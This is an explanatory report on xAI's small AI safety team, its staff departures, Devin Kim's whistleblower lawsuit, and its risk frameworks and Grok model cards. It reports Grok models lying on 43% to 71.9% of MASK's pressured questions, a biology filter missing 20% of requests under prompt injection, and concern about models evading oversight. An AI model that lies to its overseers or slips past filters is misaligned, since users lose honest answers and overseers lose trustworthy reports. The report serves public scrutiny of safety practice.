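# The xAI safety team: its size, its role and the criticism of Grok's safety practices

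## xAI, Grok and what a safety team does

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, and it makes the chatbot Grok. Its AI safety team consists of the employees whose job is to prevent major harms from its models, such as help with building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. The team became a matter of dispute because former staff say it had two or three people for most of 2025, at a company with more than 1,200 employees, and because researchers at other laboratories objected when xAI released its Grok 4 model that July without safety documentation.

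### The company and its names

Musk set up xAI in March 2023 with eleven researchers. Grok appeared that November as a chatbot for paying users of X, the social network (formerly Twitter) that Musk had bought the year before. In March 2025 xAI took over X in a share exchange that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. From then on, one company trained Grok, owned the network where Grok publicly replies to anyone who tags it, and employed the people who moderate that network.

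SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and Scientific American put the combined company's reported value at $1.25 trillion. By the end of March, all eleven of Musk's co-founders had left xAI, and in April a SpaceX executive, Michael Nicolls, became its president. SpaceX went public in June in the largest initial public offering to date.

xAI was renamed SpaceXAI on 6 July 2026. On 4 October, a user of X asked Musk whether SpaceXAI could become SpaceXSI, and Musk answered, "Yes, we will make that change" (Reuters, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026). The reason was political, because President Trump had just directed federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Constantin, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*, 2026). The company adopted the name SpaceX Super Intelligence, or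 SpaceXSI, later that month. Most of the relevant events happened when the company was called xAI, so "xAI" below refers to it at every stage.

The company released Grok 4.7, the current Grok model, on 21 September 2026. On 10 November Musk said that its successor, Grok 4.8, had entered reinforcement learning, a late phase of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results (EconoTimes, *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout*, 2026). In early December several versions of Grok 4.8 were still in beta testing and the larger Grok 5, once due in the first quarter of the year, had not appeared, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). Musk conceded in November that Grok 4.8 would not beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but he expected Grok 5 to do so.

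xAI is somewhat behind the leading laboratories and is trying to pass them. Its reach is unusually wide for a company in that position. People use Grok on X, in its own apps and in Tesla cars, and the US military has it on classified networks.

### What a safety team does

A safety team's work starts before a model's release, with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could give someone real help in causing severe harm. Testers might ask it the questions that someone making a biological weapon would get stuck on, or have it attack a practice computer network. They would then compare the results with what an expert could do, or a novice with a search engine. Ideally, they test a version that has not yet been trained to refuse, because refusals hide what the model can do.

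The next step is refusal training, in which the company collects harmful requests, pairs them with the answers it wants, and trains the model towards those answers. A model with too little of this training still complies with harmful requests, while one with too much may refuse a nurse who asks about overdoses. Users keep finding wordings that get past the training, known as jailbreaks, so companies add filters, which are separate programs that check the user's message or the model's draft answer and block it if it falls into a forbidden category. The company also gives the chatbot a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's first message. "Guardrails" is the usual word for the training, instructions and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests.

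Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reports that SpaceX gave the model new safeguards and that it set records on LatchBio and HackerBench, two benchmarks of how well a model blocks malicious requests in biology and cybersecurity. These benchmarks measure a model's guardrails. Dangerous-capability evaluations are meant to measure how much harm the model could do if someone got around them.

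A safety team may have the power to delay a model's launch, or it may only advise, and outsiders can seldom tell which. Laboratories try to settle launch decisions in advance with a risk management framework. xAI's published framework, titled Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework in the version of 31 December 2025, sets out which severe risks the company tests for, what results it accepts and what safeguards it applies. A framework is effective only if somebody inside the company can delay a model that fails its tests, so the safety team's standing matters at least as much as the policy's wording.

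Finally, the team usually helps write the model card, also called a system card, which a company issues with a model to report its safety tests and safeguards. Grok 4 was released without one. Cards often cover general abilities too. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, for example, has a chapter on "R&D enablement", with tests of the kind of engineering that AI companies do themselves, and another on search and factuality, including how often the model makes things up.

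Much of this work begins again with each new model, and xAI released three in under eleven weeks: Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Grok 4.7 on 21 September. Two or three people could hardly do all of this work at that pace. But headcount is a crude measure, because engineers outside the team can build filters and contractors can run tests. A large team with no say over launches might also achieve less than a small one that can block them.

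### Four jobs under one word

News stories about Grok use "safety" for at least four jobs, which different people may do.

In this report, AI safety concerns severe harms from weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act against their operators' wishes. The danger is much the same whether someone uses the model through X or an API.

Product safety deals with the more ordinary ways a feature can hurt its users or other people. Examples include a chatbot character that flirts with a child and an image tool that produces nonconsensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent.

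Model behaviour covers the chatbot's personality, tone and politics, and how it handles contested questions. The people in charge of it shape it mainly through training data and the system prompt. Changing one line of the system prompt can alter thousands of public replies within hours.

X's content moderators enforce the network's rules on all posts, whether written by people or software. They can remove a post after Grok publishes it, but they have no role in how the model works.

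Suppose a user replies to a woman's photograph on X and asks Grok to undress her. Whether the image tool complies is a product safety issue, whether Grok adds a joke is a model behaviour issue, and X's moderators decide whether the picture stays up. The AI safety team in the narrow sense may have had no part in any of this. In practice these jobs overlap, particularly at a company where one person may do two of them, and the same filter can serve several purposes. But the distinction affects what the evidence can prove. Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 are weak evidence of whether anyone had tested the model for help with pathogens, and a tiny AI safety team would not by itself show that nobody at xAI was working on image abuse.

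### Musk's case for a truth-seeking AI

Musk has a theory of AI safety that differs from the one behind most of the work above. In a television interview with Tucker Carlson in April 2023, he complained that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be politically correct, and proposed a rival that would seek the truth as far as possible and try to understand the universe. "Maximally truth-seeking" has been the slogan ever since. Musk still used it to distinguish Grok from its competitors at the launch of Grok 4.5 in July 2026, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026).

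The strongest version of the argument is that developers who train a model to assert politically convenient falsehoods teach it that deception is acceptable when it serves an approved end, and they cannot be sure it will apply that lesson only to politics. People supervise AI systems largely by asking them questions and reading the answers, so developers can no longer properly check a system that has learned to distort the truth. This problem gets worse as systems become more capable. Musk illustrates the argument with HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In the usual explanation of the story, HAL's makers built it to report accurately, its controllers then ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the crew, and HAL resolved the contradiction by killing them.

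Musk also argues, more speculatively, that an AI that cares about understanding the universe would want to keep humanity around because humans are an interesting part of it.

The argument for honesty is respectable, since safety researchers of most persuasions worry about models that deceive their overseers and think honesty is worth training for. The argument that a curious AI would treat people well is much weaker, because one can find a creature interesting and still treat it badly, as happens with laboratory mice. There is also the practical difficulty that someone has to decide which statements are convenient falsehoods, and at xAI that has meant Musk and the staff, who can be wrong or partisan.

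The theory favours fewer content restrictions. If each refusal or evasion on a sensitive subject teaches a model a little about concealing things, a developer should train in as few of them as possible. xAI presented Grok from the start as having "a rebellious streak" and as willing to answer "spicy" questions that other chatbots turned down. In early 2025 it added an "unhinged" mode, in which Grok's voice swears at users, shouts and insults them. The company's own help page described the mode's answers as deliberately offensive. This mode is only loosely connected to truth, because an insulting persona is a performance and makes no claim about the world. The connection is a dislike of chatbots that lecture adults about what they may hear, which is a defensible view about taste but has little bearing on severe risk.

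Truthfulness also does not address the danger that AI safety teams work on most. A correct recipe for a nerve agent is a true statement, and a model designed only for accuracy could be more useful to a poisoner than one that made mistakes. To make it refuse, the company needs a further rule about harm. A milder case arose in 2023, when Musk shared a screenshot in which Grok gave instructions for making cocaine. He said the information was already on the web. That is a reasonable reply where it holds, and plenty of chemistry is in libraries. But whether it holds for a given model is an empirical question, because a capable model can also correct a beginner's errors and fill in steps that textbooks leave out. The new blocks on biology and hacking requests in Grok 4.7 suggest that xAI accepts this point in practice.

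### Warnings, a bill and a rival laboratory

Much of the criticism of xAI is sharper because Musk has warned for more than a decade that advanced AI could threaten human survival. He helped found OpenAI partly out of that fear and left its board in 2018. Nolan (2025) reported on Grok 4's missing system card in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, under a headline that contrasted the omission with Musk's description of AI as more "dangerous than nukes".

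In March 2023, the month he founded xAI, Musk signed an open letter that called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. His reason for starting the company, as he told Carlson a few weeks later, was that the world needed a third option besides Google and Microsoft-backed OpenAI. The founders of other laboratories have similarly argued that if others are going to build the technology regardless, it is better for somebody careful to be among them. This is a serious argument, but it only works if the newcomer is more careful than the companies it joins.

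In August 2024, shortly before California's legislature voted on SB 1047, Musk backed the bill. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the means to shut a model down and submit to outside audits. Musk described the decision as a "tough call" but said the state should probably pass the bill, which would very likely have applied to xAI too. OpenAI opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

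xAI's own legal form had meanwhile moved the other way. Musk had incorporated it in Nevada as a public benefit corporation, a type of company that writes a public purpose into its charter and whose directors must weigh that purpose alongside shareholders' returns. By May 2024 xAI had dropped the status. Musk was at that time suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding promise to benefit humanity. It is hard to say how much the change mattered in practice, since the status obliges a company to run no particular safety test, but it removed one of the few formal commitments of this kind that xAI had made.

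More recently, on 29 September 2026, Musk and five other technology leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for companies that build frontier models to set up internal controls and outside audits, and Constantin notes that it is voluntary.

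## What former staff and court filings say about the team

When xAI introduced itself in July 2023, its website named Dan Hendrycks as an outside safety adviser. Hendrycks was the director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, as Fortune (2023) reported. He took a salary of one dollar and no shares so that he would have no financial stake in xAI. Former staff say the company assigned very few employees to run the kind of tests a safety adviser might recommend.

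### Two or three people

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, is the source of the best-known figure for the team's size. Two interviewees told the reporters that the AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, when OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams. The reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and several people familiar with Musk's thinking, and they obtained internal documents. Some interviewees asked for anonymity because they feared for their careers. Musk and xAI did not respond to a detailed request for comment.

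Devin Kim, an engineer who worked at xAI from April 2024 to September 2025 and is now suing it, gave a similar number in October 2026. He told the New York City Council that three of the company's 200 technical employees worked on AI safety training while he was there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. Kim may have been one of The Post's unnamed sources, so the two accounts may not be independent. The known names also suggest a team of about three in the late summer of 2025: Norman Mu, who led it until that December; Alex Pan, whom Kim's lawsuit mentions as a member; and Kim, who says he joined full-time that July. Hendrycks advised from outside, and there may have been other members.

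The size of the safety team, and its share of xAI's staff, depend on which jobs are counted. Three people are 1.5% of 200 technical staff and 0.25% of 1,200 employees, and according to Kim's lawsuit, thousands of workers also produced training data. In an undated job advert, *Manager, Safety Operations*, xAI sought someone in Bastrop, Texas, to lead analysts who act on rule-breaking content, process appeals and label data that teaches Grok to enforce the terms of service. xAI wrote that the role would help by "minimizing existential risks", but most of the duties are content moderation. If xAI counted these analysts, it could truthfully report a much larger safety staff without having added anyone who tests whether a model will help with pathogens.

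### Data workers and X's moderators

xAI's human data team oversees hundreds of "AI tutors", who are not counted as safety staff but label Grok's answers so that later versions improve. In the spring of 2025, Siddiqui and colleagues report, xAI sent employees on this team a waiver in which it asked them to accept work with "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content" and warned that the material might traumatise them. This is one of the better-documented parts of the investigation, because the reporters obtained a copy of the waiver and two former employees confirmed receiving it.

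Someone has to label abusive material for a model to learn to refuse it, so exposing staff to it is not in itself careless. But the purpose of the work alarmed the former employees. Two of them said that xAI had originally told several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it, and that it had changed this rule by the summer of 2025. A manager said staff listened to lewd conversations between people in Tesla cars and the cars' chatbot while training Grok to take part in such exchanges. Human resources also told the team to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit content.

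X's own safety staff repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Two people told The Post that these staff found it hard to work out which xAI team to contact. Colleagues elsewhere in the merged company might easily not know about a safety team of two or three, and this risk may not have been that team's job anyway.

### The departures of 2025

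Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's co-founders, left in August 2025 to start a venture capital firm that he said would support AI safety research and back start-ups. He parted from Musk on warm terms and made no public complaint about safety at xAI. His exit shows little more than that a founder cared about AI safety and chose to fund it elsewhere.

The departures in early December involved safety work more directly. The Post reports that a small group of senior leaders oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour, and that three of them announced that month that they were leaving. It doesn't name them, but the jobs match those of three people identified in other reports: Mu for AI safety, Vincent Stark for product safety, and Alex Chen for Grok's personality and behaviour. Some later articles place these exits in February 2026, in the same week as those of two co-founders. The Post's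 date is more reliable, and it means that xAI lost the leads of all three functions a few weeks before Grok's sexualised images of real people became a worldwide scandal. The three therefore cannot have left in response to the scandal. There is also no good evidence that their leaving caused it, since former staff say the company had begun loosening its rules on sexual content months earlier.

In a farewell post on X, Mu called leading the team a "great privilege" and credited the team with xAI's first official risk management framework, its first model cards and several rounds of safety training. That is a respectable output for so few people in one year, and it contradicts the harshest descriptions of xAI, in which nobody did any safety work.

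### Devin Kim's lawsuit

The fullest account from inside the company is the *Complaint* (2026) that the law firm Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight filed for Kim against xAI and SpaceX in Santa Clara County, California, on 9 June 2026. It gives one side's version of events and was written to win a case, so everything in the next five paragraphs is allegation unless marked otherwise.

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. Before joining, he had asked to speak with Hendrycks and the co-founder Guodong Zhang about safety. He built the software xAI used to collect training data. In December 2024 xAI promoted him to lead research tools, and he began reporting to another co-founder, Jimmy Ba. That month, after the release of Grok's image generator, he complained to Ba and Hendrycks that safety had too few resources. In January 2025 he warned that Grok could give usable guidance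 on making bombs or biological weapons.

Kim repeated the warning in July, and proposed stronger tests for biological risk and more refusal training. Ba resisted guardrails for Grok 4, which xAI was about to release, and told Kim and others that "AI safety is useless". In the autumn of 2024, Ba had said that "AI will kill us all anyway" and that he just wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. Kim also accuses Ba of misdescribing a coding model in August 2025 to avoid tests required by European rules, until Musk intervened. If he did, there should be correspondence showing it, so this claim is easier to check than a remembered remark.

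After Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, Kim moved to the AI safety team full-time. He collected data on catastrophic risks and continued a project he had begun with Hendrycks in June on Grok's political bias and its treatment of racial groups. He concluded that the latest model systematically discriminated against some groups because of how xAI had trained it. In August he sent a written report to the legal department, and he later presented the findings to Hendrycks, the safety team, the head of legal and Musk. The complaint includes no test results, so outsiders cannot judge the finding.

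On Friday 12 September, Kim updated Musk on the project. Musk told him that he had asked Ba to name a single rubric that xAI used to evaluate its models, and that Ba could not. The following Monday evening, Ba took Kim to an interview room, said the safety project was "not working out" and fired him, days before Kim and Hendrycks were due to demonstrate their work. Kim called Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected that there was no basis for the dismissal. Kim wrote to Musk that night to ask for his job back and got no reply.

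Kim adds that most of the safety team then left xAI, but he gives no names or dates. In a team of this size, "most" may mean two people, and Mu, who left in December, would be one of them.

Kim, an engineer, says he warned about bombs and bioweapons, but the work he was about to present in September 2025 mainly concerned racial and political bias. Several news reports leave out the bias work and say he lost his job for the warnings. Weapons risks and bias call for different tests, and xAI could have handled one badly and the other well. Kim also alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his shares from vesting, a separate motive from silencing him.

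A trial would depend mainly on Ba's reasons for the dismissal, so the case may not settle how safe Grok was. California's whistleblower law protects employees who had reasonable cause to believe they were reporting a violation, so Kim does not have to prove that xAI broke any weapons or discrimination law. If he shows that his reports contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway.

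xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the suit, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Four months later, Kim's account of his dismissal was still an allegation.

### An ally and an employer

Hendrycks is the most important witness in Kim's account. Kim says Hendrycks heard his early warnings, worked with him on the bias project and defended him on the night of the dismissal. According to Kim, Hendrycks also called later that night and said Ba kept changing his explanation for the dismissal.

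Kim and Hendrycks are now close colleagues. Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, and Claims Journal notes that the Center named Kim its president the week before the publication reported on the suit. Kim therefore has a professional interest in being known for standing up for AI safety, and Hendrycks would be testifying for the president of his own nonprofit. This is no reason to think that either is lying, and Hendrycks, who was also xAI's adviser, gains little by siding with a dismissed employee against the company. But a court would want emails, or a witness with no connection to the Center, before relying on their account of what Ba said in private.

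### The hearing in New York

*'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the New York City Council subpoenaed SpaceX in September 2026 to appear at a public hearing on AI safety, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to testify under oath. SpaceX missed the session on 5 October. After the council threatened to go to the state's Supreme Court, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager of global government affairs at SpaceX, testified by video on 16 October, according to Calibre800's *NY CONSIDERA ‘INACEPTABLES’ LAS EXPLICACIONES DE SPACEX SOBRE LOS RIESGOS* (2026).

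Kim appeared at the same hearing, where he repeated the remarks he attributes to Ba and gave his figure of three technical staff out of 200. He also told the committee that xAI had considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable, Calibre800 reports. Castillo Madrid said under oath that she was unaware of Kim's dismissal and his allegations.

*xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters afterwards that she believed the witness was "lying even under oath". Menin offered no proof, and a manager who handles government relations could be unaware of one engineer's exit. It is harder to see why the company sent the witness unprepared, because Kim's suit had been in the national news since June and anyone preparing for a hearing on this company's safety record would expect a question about it. The published accounts of the hearing do not mention the witness challenging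 Kim's headcount.

### Ba or Musk

Former staff disagree about who was responsible for the neglect they describe. Kim blames Ba, who he says ignored Musk's instructions to obey the law and test the company's models properly. Ba is not a defendant, and the complaint does not include his version of events. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) describes Ba as the co-founder "who led research and safety efforts". That description and Kim's could both be accurate, although they sound like opposites. If Ba was in charge of safety but thought it was useless, that would explain how he could end a safety project in one evening.

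Two other former employees, both anonymous, blamed Musk. They spoke to The Verge for Field (2026), *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, published on 13 February, three days after Ba announced his departure. One called safety a "dead org" at xAI. The other, as quoted in Tangermann's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company’s Carelessness*, said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a kind of censorship. At least one of them had left before that month's wave of exits, according to Ha (2026), *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?*. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that Musk attributed the wave to a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution", which had meant parting with some people.

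These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kim, who met Musk in person in September 2025, describes Musk's attitude to legal compliance and formal testing that month. The Verge's source was talking about what Grok may say and draw, a few months later. Musk may well have wanted both tests for bioweapons and a chatbot that refuses less, since he believes truth-seeking AI should have few content restrictions. Kim's lawyers also had a tactical reason to be gentle with Musk, because a dismissal looks more clearly retaliatory if the employee was carrying out the owner's wishes.

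Even Kim's account reflects badly on Musk. According to Kim, Musk knew by 12 September that the man supervising model evaluation could not name a rubric. Three days later that man dismissed the engineer who had been briefing Musk, and Ba remained at xAI for another five months.

In April 2026, Musk gave his view of what makes AI safe when he testified in his unsuccessful lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the people building the most advanced AI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Musk worried most about safety when somebody else was in control. The Post's reporting gives that suggestion some support. Two people told its reporters that in 2025 Musk championed "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to Grok.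 A company that needs no financial return has little reason to watch that measure closely.

### "Everyone's job is safety"

In February 2026, Musk responded to reports that xAI's safety organisation was dead by posting on X that "everyone's job is safety". Two cryptocurrency sites, MEXC and CryptoRank, carry an article with a longer version of his argument, but its details are less certain than the post. According to the article, Musk wrote that Tesla and SpaceX make the safest cars and rockets in the world without a massive independent safety department. He described separate safety departments as often "fake", with no real power to improve the product, and said they exist to reassure outsiders.

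He has a point about departments without power, and an engineer who builds a system can often fix a flaw faster than a reviewer can write it up.

The comparison with cars and rockets is weaker. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses SpaceX's launches and a US road safety agency can order Tesla to recall cars, so outside bodies do part of the safety work that Musk says is everybody's job. SpaceX has also had a vice president for build and flight reliability, which is a specialised safety role under another name. Rocket failures are easy to see, but a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen behaves normally in nearly every conversation, so its makers will probably miss the danger unless they assign someone with the right training to look for it. An engineer improving Grok's coding cannot do that in spare moments.

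A separate safety team can also report bad news without delaying its own product, and it gives other employees somebody to call, which X's safety staff did not have. If safety is everyone's job, it is unclear who should answer the message, and when something goes wrong it is hard to find out who approved it. But a separate team also needs support from the company's leaders. Kim was on one when Ba fired him, and if his account is right, the team protected neither him nor the project.

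### Hiring, and the team now

xAI has tended to promise more staff after a scandal. In May 2025, after an employee's unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, it announced a team to watch the chatbot's answers around the clock. After the image scandal of early 2026 it tried to recruit more people to the AI safety team and advertised several new roles, Siddiqui and colleagues report. One was for a manager to deal with law enforcement. Another was for an engineer to build models that detect "violative content in areas like abuse, spam, and child safety". These are useful jobs, and the scandal had shown the need for them. They mostly belong to product safety and moderation, though, so they would do little for the work that two or three people had been doing on weapons and cyberattacks.

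The company was also losing technical staff in general. In *The SpaceXAI Exodus*, Wayt counted more than 50 researchers and engineers who had worked on Grok and left after SpaceX bought xAI. It is unclear how many of them had worked on safety.

A safety team of some kind still exists. When Menin told the October hearing that she had used Grok to make a sexualised image of herself within seconds, Castillo Madrid answered that her safety team "could look into that specific instance", according to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026). The model cards and the new safeguards in Grok 4.7 also suggest that people are doing this work. The reports of the hearing do not record how many people are on the team, who leads it or whether it can delay a launch.

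## What xAI has published about safety, and how outsiders judge it

The risk management framework and model cards that Mu's small team produced in 2025 grew out of a pledge xAI had made the year before. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, xAI and fifteen other companies promised to publish frameworks for severe risks before the next summit, in France. Each company was to state what level of risk it would find intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level, and to hold back any model that it could not keep below it.

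xAI (2025) dated the first draft of its *Risk Management Framework* 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. In a copy from ten days later, the policy covered only "future models not currently in development" (xAI, 2025). That left out Grok 4, which had been in training since about September 2024, according to a data disclosure that xAI (2025) attached to a later version.

xAI had not settled its limits either. The draft has "X%" beside each test, followed by an example, such as 15% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems on which expert virologists average 22.1%. It did contain one firm rule: safeguards were adequate only if Grok's results stayed within the stated limits.

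xAI planned to release an updated version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May that xAI had missed this deadline, and the final text appeared on 20 August, more than three months late. By then Grok 4 had been on sale for six weeks.

### Grok 4's missing model card

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card. The following week Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote on X that xAI's handling of safety was "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless". He conceded that other laboratories' practices had problems, but said that they at least tested their models before release and published something about the results, and that xAI did neither. Hendrycks replied that xAI had run dangerous-capability evaluations on Grok 4. He gave no results, and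 he could hardly dispute the missing documentation.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) came out on 20 August, together with the framework. With its safeguards off, Grok 4 scored 60% on the virology test through the API and 71% in the web version, around three times the experts' average. It also beat experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. xAI described biology as the area of highest concern and reported that it had put filters for biological and chemical weapons on all its products.

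The card partly supports Hendrycks, since it shows that xAI did run such tests. But xAI reported on the versions of Grok 4 available in August and did not date the tests, so the card doesn't show what the company knew on 9 July or when it added the filters. The card also shows that the omission mattered, because people spent six weeks using a model that outscored specialists on virology problems before xAI published any account of how it prevented misuse.

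Barak and Marks both worked for competitors, as Barak acknowledged in his post, and the competitors' records were mixed. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that April with no system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model, and Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro arrived weeks after the model. Nolan also noted that other laboratories had faced criticism over delays. This is a good reason to discount words like "reckless", but not to doubt the complaint itself, which anyone could check and which Willison (2025), an independent programmer and blogger, also made that month. Publishing late is also different from having no practice of publishing, and xAI had issued no card for any model before the Grok 4 card.

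### Two limits and a set of filters

xAI (2025) built the final framework around two dangers, malicious use and loss of control. On malicious use, it concentrated on requests that could lead to more than one hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. It regarded exact scenarios for loss of control as speculative, and so chose to measure tendencies that might make such an outcome more likely.

For testing, xAI sorts model behaviour into three groups. "Abuse potential" is how easily a user can get harmful help, for instance with a jailbreak. "Concerning propensities" are tendencies such as lying and flattery. "Dual-use capabilities" are skills like virology and hacking, which are useful for both research and attacks. xAI measures these skills with the safeguards off.

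xAI's safeguards are most specific for biological and chemical weapons. The company worked with SecureBio, RAND and other specialist bodies to identify five steps at which a weapon-maker would need help: planning, getting round supply controls, obtaining materials, understanding the theory and carrying out the laboratory methods. Filters check conversations for these topics and block the answer. xAI relied on refusals alone against cyberattacks, because outside testers had found its models weaker than a human professional. AgentWiki's *xAI and Grok* records that xAI released the weights of Grok-1. The company has also released those of Grok 2.5, and anyone can run these older models without its filters.

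xAI set two numerical conditions for release. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to lie on fewer than 1 in 2 questions in a test called MASK. The other ten example limits in the draft disappeared, and so did the rule that safeguards were adequate only within the limits. There was some sense in replacing limits on knowledge with a limit on answers, because a model can know a great deal of virology and still refuse to share it. But xAI kept a sentence from the draft that allows for releases whose benefits outweigh the risk a benchmark has identified. With the firm rule gone, the two limits had much less force.

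The framework also names no person or committee that approves a release or can stop one, though it assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers and promises to protect employees who anonymously report breaches. Some of the wording became softer between February and August. In the draft, xAI "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat, but in the final text it "may notify" them if it decides this is warranted.

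xAI said its security standards were good enough to keep a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information. However, the journalist Brian Krebs reported two cases in 2025 in which people with access had left xAI API keys on the public site GitHub. Each leak made it possible to use dozens of models, but not to copy them.

### Fewer than one lie in two

MASK, which Hendrycks co-authored, is meant to separate lying from being wrong. The tester puts the model in a situation where a lie would be useful, perhaps by telling it to act as a company's publicist, and records its answer. In a separate conversation, the tester asks neutrally what the model believes. The model has lied if it holds a consistent belief and its first answer explicitly contradicts that belief. Evasive answers do not count as lies.

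Grok 4 lied on 43% of the questions, which is under the 50% limit, so it passed. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) reports 49% for the version that reasons before it answers and 46% for the version that responds directly, so both passed too. MASK has 1,000 questions, so chance alone can move a result near 50% by about three points either way. A new set of similar questions could easily have put the reasoning version over the limit.

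A pass means that the model told outright lies on fewer than half of these questions when using xAI's system prompt. The other answers were not necessarily truthful, since some may have been evasions. A rate of 49% also does not mean that Grok 4.1 lies to ordinary users half the time, because most people do not pressure it to lie.

The link to loss of control is weaker still. MASK's instructions pressure the model to lie, so a high score may partly reflect obedience, whereas the fear about advanced AI is that a model will deceive its overseers for reasons of its own. A post on the blog AI Lab Watch, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". That is slightly too strong, since a model that readily lies on request is harder to supervise, but a passing score of 49% is very little evidence about the danger the limit was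 supposed to address. The limit is also strangely lenient for a company whose founder's theory of safety rests on truthfulness.

xAI exceeded the limit within a week of setting it. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a model built for programming. xAI wrote that the result did not pose serious concerns because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The framework has no exemption for coding models, and *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes that xAI did not directly acknowledge the breach. This may also be the coding model that, according to Kim's lawsuit, Ba misdescribed that month to avoid European tests.

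The excuse has some merit because MASK does not measure whether code works. But programmers need to know whether an agent has made the fix it reports, and xAI later built a test for this. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives the new model a score of 84% for honestly reporting its own work, higher than the three rival models in the comparison.

The limit on weapons questions is harder to check. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI reports that its filter missed 3% of restricted biology requests, within the 1 in 20 limit. When testers added a prompt injection, text meant to trick the filter, it missed 20%. That is not strictly a breach, because the model behind the filter may still refuse, and the framework doesn't specify whether the limit applies under attack. But a real attacker would try such tricks. To its credit, xAI also admitted in the card that its earlier refusal results covered only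 English, though it had presented them as covering six languages.

### Two laws and the end of the limits

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. xAI issued a new version of its framework, titled Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, in the last days of 2025 and stated in it that the framework complied with the law.

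SB 53 explains the timing and the main changes. xAI adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident, or $1 billion in damage, and includes a model evading its developer's control. It also promised to review risks such as evasion of oversight before using a model extensively inside the company. xAI did not change either numerical limit.

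xAI (2026), in the version that took effect six months later, on 30 June 2026, no longer gives a figure for dishonesty or for restricted questions, or lists the tests by name. On paper the rule for release is stricter than before, because xAI must now find a model's risks acceptable before the public can use it. But the document explains "acceptable" in terms of risk tiers that it does not set out, and it still does not name who makes the judgement. Outsiders could see that 71.9% was above the old limit of 50%, but they cannot check a model against the new standard.

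xAI gave no reason in the text for dropping the numbers. One possible reason is legal. Once a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, each precise promise becomes a liability, and xAI had already broken one. Another is that it rewrote the document to suit European rules. The new version borrows its terms from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which has three chapters. In July 2025 xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It refused the chapters on transparency and copyright because, it said, the other parts of the rules would badly harm innovation and the copyright provisions overreached. Signatories must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so regulators may have more detail than the public does.

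In the 2026 text, xAI now accepts that frontier models working as agents can give hackers meaningful help, and it adds filters and monitoring to the refusals it relied on before.

### The model cards of 2026

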